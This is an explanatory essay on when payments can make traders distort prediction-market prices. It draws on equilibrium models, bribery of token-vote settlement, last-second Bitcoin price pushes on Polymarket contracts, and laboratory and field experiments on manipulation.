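Alice's signal is high 90% of the time, so making herself believable costs her about $2.50 on average, but it doesn't increase the average payment she receives. The probability of the event is 0.63 before anyone trades, and because Bob draws correct conclusions, his closing price must also average 0.63. The payer therefore pays $63 on average without raising the average forecast.

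Alice would still trade honestly if the payment were smaller. If she were paid 20 cents for each cent of the closing price, convincing Bob would earn her only $2, less than the $2.10 it costs to pretend. The limit is about 21 cents per cent. So a price-linked payment can be too small to matter if it depends on a closing price that someone else sets. The limit is this high because Alice has only two possible signals, whose honest prices are 10 cents apart. If she had a range of signals whose honest prices were a cent apart, and each raised the closing price by a cent, passing off a 0.54 signal as a 0.55 one would cost her about 2 cents, and the limit would fall to about 2 cents per cent.

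### When Alice cannot prove her signal

In the numerical example, Alice would go as high as 0.827 to convince Bob if her signal was high, but only as high as 0.747 if it was low. Chen and colleagues prove that a separating equilibrium exists exactly when the first limit is at least as high as the second. This condition always holds if the two traders' signals are independent, as they are here.

It can fail when the signals are related. In another of their examples, with one of its parameters set to 0.01, Bob's signal is the opposite of Alice's 98% of the time. The event is certain if both signals are high, and otherwise has a probability of at most about 2%. If Alice's signal is low, Bob's is probably high, and convincing him that hers is high too would raise the closing price from 0.02 to 1. With a bounty of $1 for each cent, this is worth about $96 to her on average. If her signal really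 is high, Bob's is probably low, and convincing him is worth only about $4. So when Alice's signal is high, she can't find a price that she would pay for but wouldn't pay for if her signal were low.

Even when a separating equilibrium exists, the traders may end up in a different one. In the first example, Alice could move the price to 0.64 whatever her signal. Bob would then learn nothing from her and would set the closing price at 0.99 or 0.09, depending on his own signal. Chen and colleagues call this a pooling equilibrium. They give several reasons to expect separation instead. One is that separation leaves the paid trader better off under certain conditions, but those conditions don't hold in this example. Pooling costs Alice $2.10 the 10% of the time her signal is low, or 21 cents on average, while separating costs her about $2.50. Her outside payment averages $63 either way, so she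 would prefer to pool.

Bob may also be unsure whether Alice has an outside payment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she does. If she doesn't and her signal is high, she honestly moves the price to 0.64. If Bob trusts that move, a paid Alice with a low signal can make it too, which costs her $2.10 and gains her nearly $10. She no longer has to imitate a paid trader with a high signal, who might have moved the price to 0.747 to prove her signal was high. Chen and colleagues show that full separation is impossible here however small the chance of a payment, as long as the payment is large enough to make copying worthwhile.

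The damage depends on how often Alice has a reason to cheat. In this example she has both a payment and a low signal only 1% of the time, so Bob can treat a price of 0.64 as about 99% reliable. His closing price is about a tenth of a cent too low when Alice has a high signal and nearly 10 cents too high when she is cheating.

### Why manipulators might improve a forecast

In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) study a manipulator who wants trading profit but also wants the price to be close to a target. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and how widely it varies. In their model, the average target has no effect on prices, but making the target less predictable can make prices more accurate on average.

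The market follows the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. Traders submit orders together, and competing market makers see only the total and set the price at the contract's expected value. If everyone expects the manipulator to buy 50 contracts, the market makers subtract 50 from the total, so only the unexpected part of the order moves the price. The manipulator therefore can't raise the price by buying the expected 50, but the price falls if they buy none.

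In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson explains that a manipulator can still move the price on a particular day by buying more than others expect. But across all the days on which traders might face a manipulator, their overestimates and underestimates of how much the manipulator will buy cancel out. For the same reason, Alice's payment couldn't raise Bob's average closing price.

The gain in accuracy comes from people who do research because they expect to profit from the manipulator's mistakes. In a simplified version of Kyle's market, suppose a contract's value has a standard deviation of 20 cents, and anyone who spends $5 on research learns the value exactly. Researchers hide their orders among those of uninformed traders, whose total order has a standard deviation of 100 contracts. This version treats an unpredictable manipulator as another uninformed trader, whose arrival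 raises the standard deviation of the total uninformed order to 200 contracts.

| Number of researchers | Share of the variance in value that the price resolves | Profit for each before research costs, no manipulator | Profit for each before research costs, with manipulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | 67% | $4.71 | $9.43 |
| 3 | 75% | $2.89 | $5.77 |
| 4 | 80% | $2.00 | $4.00 |

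Without the manipulator, only one researcher can cover the $5 cost of research, because a second would reduce the profit to $4.71 each. With the manipulator, three can cover it, and the share of the variance that the price resolves rises from 50% to 75%. If there were still only one researcher, the price would be exactly as accurate as without the manipulator, because that researcher would trade twice as much. So manipulators help in this version only if they attract new research. The 2004 draft was titled *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, but the published paper claims only that a manipulator "can" help.

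### What rivals know and what they can afford

Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, object that Hanson and Oprea's model assumes that traders know the average and spread of the manipulator's targets. They also note that the result doesn't apply to scoring-rule markets. An LMSR changes the price by the same amount whoever places the order, so only the other traders can adjust for manipulation.

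In Huang and Shoham's model, the manipulator has no private signal, wants the highest possible closing price and doesn't care about trading losses. If the other trader knows this, the manipulator's trade has no effect on the closing price. If the other trader suspects nothing, the manipulator pretends to have the highest signal. If the other trader is unsure, the manipulator may have to pick at random from several high signals, because always choosing the highest would look suspicious.

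The batch-of-goods market has only one high signal, a broken unit, so the manipulator always moves the price to 0.91. If Bob's own unit survived, he closes at 0.48 when he knows he is facing a manipulator and at 0.90 when he suspects nothing. If he initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a manipulator, he closes at 0.61, because broken units are rare enough that a manipulator is the more likely explanation for the high price. But he also closes at 0.61 when Alice is honest and her unit really did break, so his suspicion makes her information less useful. People who rely on forecasts may react in the same way. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which suspicion alone led managers to make worse decisions.

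Errors cancel only if traders know how common manipulation is. If Bob correctly believes that 10% of first traders are manipulators, his closing price is still right on average, as Hanson and Oprea's reasoning suggests. If 10% are manipulators but he suspects none, his closing price averages 0.52 when his unit survived, instead of the correct 0.48.

Hanson and Oprea's model also places no limit on what traders can spend. Suppose a manipulator has pushed an LMSR price down to 0.30, b is $100 and a rival believes 0.90. The rival would have to risk $194.59 to raise the price to 0.90. A rival with $60 can raise it only to 0.62, so four such rivals are needed to reach 0.90, assuming the manipulator doesn't push again. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports laboratory evidence that well-funded manipulators can destroy a market's ability to pool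 information.

Money also doesn't help rivals who can't learn what the bribed trader knows. In the two-coin market, if Alice takes $80 to keep quiet about her coin, Bob has no reason to move the price from 0.50, even if he has a million dollars.

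## When a small payment does move a rational trader

A $5 offer fails when collecting it would cost the trader more than $5. That cost depends on the terms of the offer, who receives it, and how the contract settles. A payer may be able to choose any of these.

### A payment for each cent

A price-linked bounty has no target to reach, so the premise that collecting it costs at least some fixed amount no longer holds. How far the trader moves the price depends on the bounty's rate. Suppose a payer offers 10 cents for every cent the final price is below $1 because of the trader. In the formula below, this rate is c = $10, because lowering the price from $1 to $0 would earn $10.

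As the trader lowers the final price r, the bounty grows at the rate c. Expected trading profit shrinks at the rate b(q − r)/(r(1 − r)), which is the slope of the threshold b·D(q‖r). The trader stops where the two rates are equal:

b(q − r)/(r(1 − r)) = c.

At r = q the left-hand side is zero, so any positive rate has some effect. The table shows the effect on the trader who believes 0.90 when b = $100.

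| Payment for each cent below 1 | Price the trader leaves | Trading profit given up | Extra bounty from distorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.01 | 0.899 | under $0.01 | under $0.01 |
| $0.10 | 0.890 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| $1 | 0.684 | $13.22 | $21.62 |
| $2 | 0.415 | $52.09 | $97.08 |
| $5 | 0.176 | $125.91 | $362.13 |

At low rates, the price moves by roughly c/b times q(1 − q), so the effect is largest when the trader's probability q is 0.50. An offer of 10 cents per cent moves the price by about 2.5 cents for a trader who puts the probability at 0.50, and by about 1 cent for one who puts it at 0.90.

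A price-linked bounty is an expensive way to distort a price, because the payer also pays for the cents by which the price would have been below 1 anyway. At $2 for each cent below 1, a price of 0.415 costs the payer $117.08. A fixed bounty of just over $52.09 would produce the same price, but the payer would have to know the trader's belief to set it, whereas a price-linked bounty has some effect whatever the trader believes.

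Starting the payments at a lower price saves the payer money, but the rate must again exceed a minimum to have any effect. If the payer pays only for cents below 0.50, the trader must give up $36.81 of expected profit before earning any payment. The trader ignores any rate below about $3.79 for each cent, and just above that rate moves the price straight to about 0.23. A low rate may also have no effect if the payment depends on a closing price that somebody else sets, as in Chen and colleagues' flu example.

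### Traders with no profit to lose

A trader whose belief equals the current price has an honest profit of zero, so they give up nothing by staying out and very little by making a small push. At a belief and price of 0.50, with b = $100, pushing the price to 0.49 costs 2 cents on average and pushing it to 0.45 costs 50 cents. Pushing it to 0.30 costs $8.72, compared with $79.42 for the trader who believes 0.90. A $10 offer for a price of 0.30 should therefore fail with the informed trader and succeed with the uninformed one.

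Even then, the payment may not do the payer much good. Paying uninformed traders to stay out has no effect, since they had no reason to trade. If they are paid to push the price instead, better-informed traders will correct it unless those traders are short of cash or mistake the push for new information.

Fees protect against the smallest offers. The earlier example had a fee of 5 cents for each cent of price movement. With that fee, an uninformed trader who would otherwise pay no fees should ignore a price-linked bounty of less than 5 cents for each cent the price moves. But the fee adds only $1 to the cost of pushing the price to 0.30, so the $10 offer still succeeds.

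The threshold depends on the profit that traders expect, even if they are wrong. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Dai, Jia and Yu, classifies traders in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. About 242,000 wallets in its "retail/other" group lost a total of $3.2 million, before fees, in periods without signs of manipulation. As a group, these traders would have been better off not trading, even if nobody paid them to stay out. But a trader who overrates their own information will want compensation for the profits they wrongly expect to make.

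A tiny payment can also improve a forecast. In the market on whether Alice's and Bob's coins match, neither person trades at a price of 0.50, because neither coin is informative alone. Suppose somebody pays Alice 3 cents to move the price to 0.51 if her coin shows heads and to 0.49 if it shows tails. The move costs her 2 cents on average, and she has no reason to lie. If Bob knows about the arrangement, he can work out from the new price whether the coins match and make between $67 and $71 by moving the price to 0 or 1.

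### Pushing the price and putting it back

Even an informed trader may be able to collect a bounty for almost nothing if they can reverse the price change afterward. Suppose the payer promises to pay the bounty as soon as the price touches 0.30. If nobody else trades in the meantime, a trader who believes the right price is 0.90 can sell until the price reaches 0.30, collect the bounty, and then buy until it reaches 0.90.

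| Trade | Result if the event happens | Result if it does not | Average result at a belief of 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 to 0.30 | −$51.08 | +$33.65 | −$42.61 |
| 0.30 to 0.90 | +$109.86 | −$194.59 | +$79.42 |
| Total | +$58.78 | −$160.94 | +$36.81 |

The totals are the same as for moving the price straight from 0.50 to 0.90, so the detour costs nothing before fees and a one-cent bounty is enough. The $79.42 threshold for a price of 0.30 applies only if the trader has to leave the price there.

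With the same fee as before, the detour's extra 40 cents of price movement costs $2, so the threshold becomes $2. The trader also risks someone else trading first. A rival can't increase the trader's loss from pushing the price down, but can take the profit from moving it back up.

If a rival who also believes the probability is 0.90 trades first, the trader ends up $79.42 worse off on average than with honest trading. Ignoring fees, a $5 bounty is worth taking only if the chance of this happening is below about 6%. The trader might therefore accept the bounty in a market where people trade once an hour but refuse it in one where automated traders respond within a second.

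The payer gets a price of 0.30 for a moment. That is worthless if the company looks at the forecast the next day, but it could be valuable if the company has promised to cancel a product as soon as the price reaches 0.30.

### Bribing the people who settle the contract

A payer can also try to influence the people who decide what the contract pays, instead of the price. Some blockchain markets settle disputed contracts by a vote among holders of a digital token. *Accord* (2026), a paper on blockchain arbitration, reports that in March 2025 one actor with about 25% of the votes in UMA, one such system, changed the outcome of a $7 million Polymarket market.

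That actor already held the votes, whereas *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to buy a result that costs nothing if it works. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, credits the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose voters must vote "yes" or "no" on whether an event happened, and each voter who sides with the majority receives a reward P. If voters expect each other to tell the truth, each can earn P by doing the same. Now suppose the event did not happen, but an attacker wants the majority to vote "yes". The attacker promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, ε, to everyone who votes "yes", but only if the majority votes "no".

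| | You vote "no" | You vote "yes" without the offer | You vote "yes" with the offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most others vote "no" | P | 0 | P + ε |
| Most others vote "yes" | 0 | P | P |

With the offer, voting "yes" pays more whatever the others do. If P is $10 and ε is $1, a voter who expects a "no" majority expects to earn $11 by voting "yes" and $10 by voting "no". A voter who expects a "yes" majority expects to earn $10 by voting "yes" and nothing by voting "no". Voters who care only about money therefore all vote "yes", and the attacker owes them nothing.

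The argument that small bounties fail assumes that the bounty is smaller than the cost of collecting it. That assumption is false here, because an honest voter gives up $10 by voting "yes" against a "no" majority, and the attacker has promised $11 for that vote. The attacker has to promise a large payment, even though they expect never to make it.

Voters might try to exploit the offer by splitting their votes. As a group, they would earn the most if 51% voted "no" and 49% voted "yes", because the truth would win and the 49% would collect the bribe. Buterin points out that this plan fails because each person assigned to vote "no" would earn more by voting "yes".

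The attack becomes expensive if it fails. With 1,001 voters, the attacker could owe $11 each to as many as 500 of them, or $5,500 in total. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that anyone who would lose from the false result has reason to make a larger offer for the opposite vote. Only the loser of this contest pays the bribes, so an attacker who might face a richer rival takes a considerable risk. A commenter on the post suggests that the takeover fight between Mesa Petroleum and Unocal was a real case of two such offers.

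There is little evidence that anyone has used the attack against a blockchain. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) classifies it as theoretical. Buterin notes that Bitcoin's mining system has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that an attacker would doubt the attack could succeed.

The trick works on voters because their reward depends on agreeing with one another. Once everyone votes "yes", a lone "no" voter loses P. Traders have the opposite incentive, because they profit from correcting a distorted price. If the attacker pays only when the push fails, traders earn nothing for leaving the price distorted after a successful push, so they would correct it.

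Voters may also have less to lose. If a false result would cost a token holder $1,000, but their vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding it, voting falsely costs them $1 on average. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations run by token votes, cites this lack of influence as a reason spreading votes widely can make bribery cheaper. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, similarly finds that many small blockchain miners can be cheaper to bribe, because most of the harm from an attack falls on others.

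However, the attacker must be able to check how people voted. *B-Privacy* (2025) models bribery when voters cannot prove how they voted. An attacker can still make payment depend on the overall result, but cannot simply pay everyone who voted "yes".

### Traders who control the outcome

On the prediction-market platform Augur, the people whose votes settle a contract can also bet on it. Chakraborty and Das apply their two-player model to this situation in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. Every threshold so far depends on the assumption that trading and accepting bounties don't change the chance of the event, which no longer holds when traders have control over the outcome.

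Alice trades before Bob, and each has a private signal. They then each vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average vote, which is $0, $0.50 or $1. The price opens at 0.50. Bob might not trade, in which case he votes according to his signal.

Suppose b = $100 and Alice moves the price to 0.80. She now earns more if the average vote is high, so Bob can be sure she will vote 1. If he votes 1 as well, the contract is worth $1, and he makes $22.31 by moving the price to 1. If he votes 0, the contract is worth $0.50, and he makes the same $22.31 by moving the price back to 0.50. Alice can't push the price higher without making it more profitable for Bob to vote against her. At 0.85, he would make $16.25 by agreeing and $33.67 by disagreeing.

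In the equilibrium where they cooperate, Alice moves the price to 0.80 and both vote 1, or she moves it to 0.20 and both vote 0. She makes $47.00 and Bob makes $22.31, for a total of $69.31, which is the most the patron can lose. They can do this without a bounty and without talking to each other. The closing price matches the outcome exactly, but they chose that outcome for profit.

A small payment moves Alice when Bob is likely enough to trade. If he is very likely to stay out, she has to predict an honest vote, and her price equals the average vote she expects. The chance of Bob staying out must be above about 83% in an example where each signal is right 60% of the time, and above about 96% when signals are right 90% of the time. Chakraborty and Das expect the incentive to be weak when each person has only a small effect on the outcome.

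When one person has a large effect on the outcome, a small bounty can change their decision. Suppose the developer who believes the launch has a 0.90 chance of being on time could guarantee a delay. Honest trading earns $36.81 on average. Selling until the price reaches 0.01 and then delaying the launch earns $68.31, which is $31.50 more. If causing a delay would cost the developer $35 at work, they would end up $3.50 worse off than with honest trading, so they should not delay the launch. A $5 bounty for a late launch would be enough to change that, although it is far less than the profit from honest trading.

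### Pushing Bitcoin's price to win a bet

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin "up" contracts pay $1 each if Bitcoin ends the window at or above its starting price. From their launch on 12 February 2026 until August, when Polymarket switched to an average, it settled them on a single price reading at the close. Someone holding "up" contracts could therefore profit by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push up its price. The contracts work like a fixed bounty for moving Bitcoin's price, and the bounty must exceed what the buyer expects to lose on the Bitcoin for the trade to be profitable.

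Dai, Jia and Yu studied 16,073 of these windows up to 8 April 2026, covering 243,155 wallets. They compared trading on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, before and after Polymarket launched these contracts. Relative to the rest of the window, the typical imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds was 50% higher after the launch. The imbalance was especially large when the contract was priced between 40 and 60 cents, so a small push could decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the last-second price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests the trading wasn't a response to lasting news.

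They then looked at the 10% of windows in which the final trading was most lopsided relative to the rest of the window. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when the final burst of Bitcoin trading went against it. This alone doesn't establish manipulation, since heavy one-way trading on real news could also overturn a result. The reversals and the timing of the change are stronger evidence.

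Hedging is another possible explanation, because firms that sell "up" contracts may buy Bitcoin to protect themselves. But when the final burst was upward, these firms had only about $1,400 at risk on average, while net Bitcoin purchases were about $1.7 million.

To estimate the gains, Dai, Jia and Yu picked out the 821 wallets that had traded in at least five of the suspicious windows and made at least $2,000 in them. These wallets made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and only $0.1 million in all the others. Retail traders lost $7.6 million of that $8.2 million, and market makers lost the rest. *Şok eden araştırma*, a Turkish news report on the research, gave a figure of about $1.28 million, but the estimate in the November 2026 version of the paper is $8.2 million.

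Choosing wallets by their profits guarantees a positive total, and some of their owners may have been lucky. Other cut-offs give totals between $4.1 million and $10.0 million. The estimate also leaves out Polymarket's fees and any losses on the Bitcoin trades. The Binance data do not show who made those trades.

A manipulator could profit from these small contracts without outweighing five minutes of Bitcoin trading. In a typical window, about $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance, while only about 105,000 contracts, each worth at most $1, changed hands on Polymarket. But Bitcoin's price typically changed by less than 0.07% over a window, so a brief push was often enough to carry it across the threshold. If someone buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin and sells it again, each 0.01% of loss costs $170. By comparison, the 821 wallets together made about $5,100 per suspicious window.

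Manipulation can be profitable even when other traders know how common it is. In the paper's model, Bitcoin dealers raise their prices less after a late purchase because they know the buyer may be trying to push the price up. This makes each push less effective, so the manipulator does best to enter only some of the time. The dealers' smaller price increases also hurt ordinary holders of "up" contracts, because when Bitcoin falls early in the window, a genuine late purchase no longer fully reverses the fall. In the paper's numerical example, these holders pay 50 cents for a contract with a 47% chance of paying $1.

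## Human traders who are paid to distort a price

Trading records rarely reveal who was trying to move a price, or how far the final price was from the correct one. Experimenters who run their own markets know both, because they choose which traders to pay and what the contract will be worth.

*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) reports the first laboratory experiment on price manipulation. Twelve traders exchanged an asset that could have any of three values. Half knew one value the asset did not have, and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to identify the true value. Six of the twelve also received a bounty that rose with the median price of the period's trades, which rewarded them for pushing the price up. They still kept their trading profits and bore their losses.

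The experimenters found no evidence that the bounty distorted prices. The other traders knew which way the bias ran and allowed for it, much as Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts. The median price is also hard to shift. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš point out in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation* that keeping a price too high for a whole period costs more than pushing it up for a moment.

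Deck and colleagues note that each of the six paid traders also had a reason to let the others push up the price. Suppose one of them loses 10 units of the experiment's currency on trades that raise each paid trader's payment by 3. The six together receive 18 more units in payments, but the one who made the trades ends up 7 units worse off.

### Misleading the people who watch the market

A payer usually wants to influence somebody who reads the price, so Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who could not trade. Tila and Porter describe the design in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*. Eight traders each started with 200 units of cash and two tickets, and every ticket would pay either 100 or nothing. Each trader had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Five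 forecasters with no clues watched the bids, asks and trades, then guessed the ticket's value and earned 250 units if they were right.

In some sessions, four of the eight traders also had a target value, either 0 or 100. Each earned 40 units on top of trading profits for every forecaster who guessed the target, up to a total of 200. The target matched the true value in half the rounds, so it carried no information about the true value.

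The design lets us estimate how much a paid trader gave up by distorting the price. Suppose tickets trade at 50 and a trader's clue points to 100, so that a ticket is worth about 67 to them. Spending all 200 units on four tickets brings an expected profit of 67. If the target is 0, the trader might instead sell their two tickets at 50, for an expected loss of 33. Pushing the price toward the target therefore costs the trader about 100 units, and pays only if it changes the guesses of at least three forecasters. The other three paid traders have the same target, so each again has a reason to let the others take the loss.

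The paid traders tried to distort the price. Average trade prices were 7 points higher when the target was 100, but did not fall when the target was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the forecasters became less accurate.

That reassurance depends on what forecasters can see. Tila and Porter showed new forecasters only a chart of completed trades and the last bids and asks from the recorded markets. The table gives the estimated share of forecasters who made the same guess as someone who had seen all eight clues, for rounds in which six of the eight clues agreed.

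| What forecasters saw | Nobody paid to mislead them | Four traders paid to mislead them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every bid, ask and trade as it happened | 74% | 68% |
| A chart of completed trades | 69% | 53% |

The 53% is statistically no better than chance. Even for forecasters who saw everything, the drop from 74% to 68% is statistically significant in this analysis, so the paid traders may have done some harm that the original study missed. Letting three people confer did not help. Groups who saw the chart did worse than individuals when there were no paid traders, and no better than chance when there were.

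### Manipulators who do not bear their trading losses

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to give manipulators the best possible chance. Eight ordinary traders each had 300 units per period, worth $1.50, to trade a contract that would pay 100 units or nothing. In most periods they were joined by a manipulator, who knew the outcome and had 1,200 units, a third of all the cash in the market. Trading gains and losses did not count toward the manipulator's pay. Thirty forecasters each split 100 units between the two outcomes, and the manipulator earned $6.25 if the forecasters put half their units on the wrong outcome and $12.50 if they put all of them on it.

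When no manipulator was active, the ordinary traders could only win money from one another, so on average they ended the period with the $1.50 they had brought. A manipulator who merely kept the forecasters at an even split earned four times as much.

In two sessions without manipulators, average prices tracked the value implied by all the traders' clues, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Closing prices in that session stayed between 50 and 65, while those in the other two ranged from 10 to 95. Forecasters new to these markets tended to put more money on the wrong outcome than on the right one. Experienced forecasters avoided that mistake but did no better than chance.

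These results come from one session per condition and only 16 periods with an active manipulator. Extra cash in the market doesn't explain them on its own, because one of the comparison sessions had just as much. But the manipulator's wealth and the unusual payment always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The balance between bids and asks in the unfilled orders still held some information about the outcome. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and asks. The forecasters who earned the most followed the balance of orders and ignored the price. This fits Tila and Porter's finding that forecasters need to see more than completed trades.

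More surprisingly, the manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, although the experiment didn't pay them for those profits. They still gave up profits that they could have made by trading honestly. For example, a trader who knows that a contract will pay 100 can make 450 units by buying ten contracts at 55 each, which is $2.25 at the ordinary traders' exchange rate. Even if the experiment had paid the manipulators for trading profits, giving up $2.25 to protect a $6.25 payment would have been worthwhile.

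### Pushing only the last price

A manipulator doesn't need extra cash if the payment depends on the price at a single moment. In Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's experiment, twelve traders dealt in an asset worth 20, 40 or 80. In half the periods of one treatment, one trader chosen at random was instead paid a flat 250 units plus 15 for every unit by which the last trade's price exceeded the period's median. Like Deck and colleagues' manipulators, this trader had no stake in trading profits.

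The manipulators tended to sell around the middle of the period to raise cash and then buy heavily in the last ten seconds. Closing prices were about 10 units further from the asset's true value than in markets where manipulation was impossible. Other traders had a reason to sell to the manipulator at inflated prices, and a few apparently tried, but they had trouble telling when one was present. When there was a manipulator, they guessed correctly 49% of the time.

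In another treatment, the chosen trader could stay out of the market and receive a guaranteed 250 units. Those who traded received the same manipulation payment as before, but were fined that amount instead if at least eight of the eleven others guessed that the manipulator had traded. Although those who traded earned 296 units on average, 22% stayed out. The rest bought less aggressively, and prices were no longer significantly less accurate than in the markets without manipulation.

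Of these market experiments, this one comes closest to offering traders a bounty they can refuse. The refusals are consistent with risk aversion, since an average of 46 extra units may not be worth the risk. Those units are hard to convert into dollars because participants received between $15 and $45 according to how their total earnings ranked. Manipulators risked only a fine and gave up no honest trading profit, so the choice doesn't show whether people compare a bounty with that profit.

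### Why some manipulators succeed

In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan report an experiment that helps separate the possible explanations, because its manipulators had ordinary amounts of cash and bore their own trading losses. They ran 196 markets, each with eight traders and four managers. One of three states of the world was true, and traders could buy a contract on each state that paid 10 units if that state was true. After seeing the trade prices, the managers voted either for one of three policies, each suited to one state, or for the status quo.

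In just over half the markets, two of the eight traders gained 1,000 units if the managers chose a policy for a particular false state, gained 100 if they chose the status quo, and lost 400 if they chose the correct policy. These traders started with cash and contracts worth 250 units. Losing all of that would have cost them half of the 500 units they stood to gain by getting the managers to choose the status quo over the correct policy.

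With no manipulators, the contract on the true state had the highest closing price in 93% to 95% of markets. With two manipulators, this fell to 75% when everybody knew they were there and 68% when the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of it. The manipulators mostly made the prices less clear and seldom made the false state look clearly more likely than the true one. Even so, they earned an average of 605 units when everybody knew about them and 667 when the others were unsure, compared with the 250 they would have earned by doing nothing if the managers chose correctly.

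| Experiment | Paid traders | Did their trading losses count? | Effect on prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | 6 of 12 | Yes | No distortion found |
| Oprea and colleagues | 4 of 8 | Yes | 7 points higher when the target was 100, no change when it was 0 |
| Deck and colleagues | 1 alongside 8 others | No | Prices became uninformative |
| Comerton-Forde and Putniņš | 1 of 12 | No | Closing price about 10 units less accurate |
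| *Manipulation and (Mis)trust* | 2 of 8 | Yes | True state ranked first in 68–75% of markets, down from 93–95% |

The number of paid traders explains little about whether manipulation succeeds, since the largest groups did the least damage. Their cash doesn't explain much either. Only Deck and colleagues' manipulators had more cash than the other traders, and manipulators with ordinary amounts succeeded in two other experiments.

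A manipulator's potential gain relative to the cost of the trades fits the results better. In the three experiments with clear damage, either trading losses didn't count or the payment was much larger than any likely loss. Oprea and colleagues' manipulators had to change several forecasters' minds just to break even. The acceptance threshold predicts this pattern, but the experiments differ in many other ways, and none of them varied the size of the bounty while holding the rest of the market fixed.

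Knowing about the manipulation helps the other traders, but not by much when the payment is large. The difference between 75% and 68% is the most direct evidence, because the two sets of markets were otherwise alike. The traders in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's study also had the advantage of knowing that the paid traders always wanted a higher price.

### The cost of suspicion

A payer may not need to move the price to spoil a forecast. In some of Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's markets, there were no manipulators, but the managers who used the prices to choose a policy didn't know that. The highest price matched the true state 95% of the time. A manager could earn 400 units by choosing the correct policy, lose 400 by choosing a wrong one, or earn 100 by keeping the status quo, so always following the highest price would have earned about 360 on average. The managers were reluctant to follow it and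 gave up 37% of what they could have earned by doing so.

Managers had reason for some caution when manipulators were present, but they were too cautious. If the highest price is right 68% of the time, following it earns 144 units on average, still more than the status quo. Managers in those markets often ignored the price or voted against it, and on average they earned less than they would have by ignoring the market entirely. They saw completed trades but not the open bids and asks, so they lacked the information that helped forecasters in the other experiments.

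In Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's markets, the gap between the best bid and the best ask was wider whenever traders thought a manipulator might be present, whether or not one was. This made trading more expensive, but prices remained about as accurate as before.

### How long a distortion lasts outside the laboratory

Laboratory markets last a few minutes, so they can't show whether traders would eventually correct a false price. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold, a website that hosts thousands of prediction markets. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to place a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, place one that lowered it by 5, or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

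Other traders partly reversed the bets, quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. But after 60 days, prices were still higher than they would otherwise have been in the markets where Rasooly and Rozzi had bet "yes", and lower where they had bet "no". Distortions faded more in markets with more traders, more activity, or a matching market on another site that gave people a second estimate to check against.

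Manifold's users were trading for leaderboard positions and money they could only give to charity, which might have made them slow to correct mistakes. A follow-up in markets whose currency could be redeemed for US dollars gave broadly similar results.

This experiment tests whether other traders correct a distorted price. The experimenters paid for the bets themselves and did not offer anyone money to trade against their beliefs. The results still show what a payer might get from a successful bribe, and a push of this size is cheap. Manifold's automated market maker holds "yes" and "no" contracts and sets prices so that the product of the two quantities stays constant. Under that rule, someone who thinks 0.50 is the right price and spends $10 to raise it to 0.55 expects to lose only about 48 cents.

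Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effects of their bets lasted because the bets were small enough to leave the price looking plausible. If so, the distortions that cost a bribed trader least are also the ones other traders are least likely to undo. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their results with an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, who placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Racetrack bettors see similar races every day and may largely agree on what the odds should be, which would make a false price easier to spot.

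When a payment depends on a closing price, even a brief distortion of that price can change the payment. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš describe RT Capital, a Canadian investment company whose fund managers pushed up closing prices 53 times in 1998 and 1999. Higher prices raised the reported value of the funds, which increased the company's fees and the managers' pay. On one occasion the trades lost about $1,200 and added $3.2 million to the reported value of the company's holdings. A fee of 0.04% on the increase would have covered the loss.

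### Small gifts and bribes

People sometimes respond to payments far too small to matter in such a comparison. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) asked participants to choose between two producers' products on behalf of a client. Participants strongly favoured a producer who had given them a small gift, even though they understood why they had received it and the client bore the cost.

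These participants' earnings didn't depend on which product they chose, so the acceptance threshold was zero and even a tiny gift exceeded it. They also kept the gift whatever they decided, so they had no selfish reason to return the favour. When the experimenters gave participants a financial stake in choosing well for the client, the gift had less influence. This is some evidence that people weigh a favour against the money they would lose by returning it, although the experimenters did not look for the point at which the two balance.

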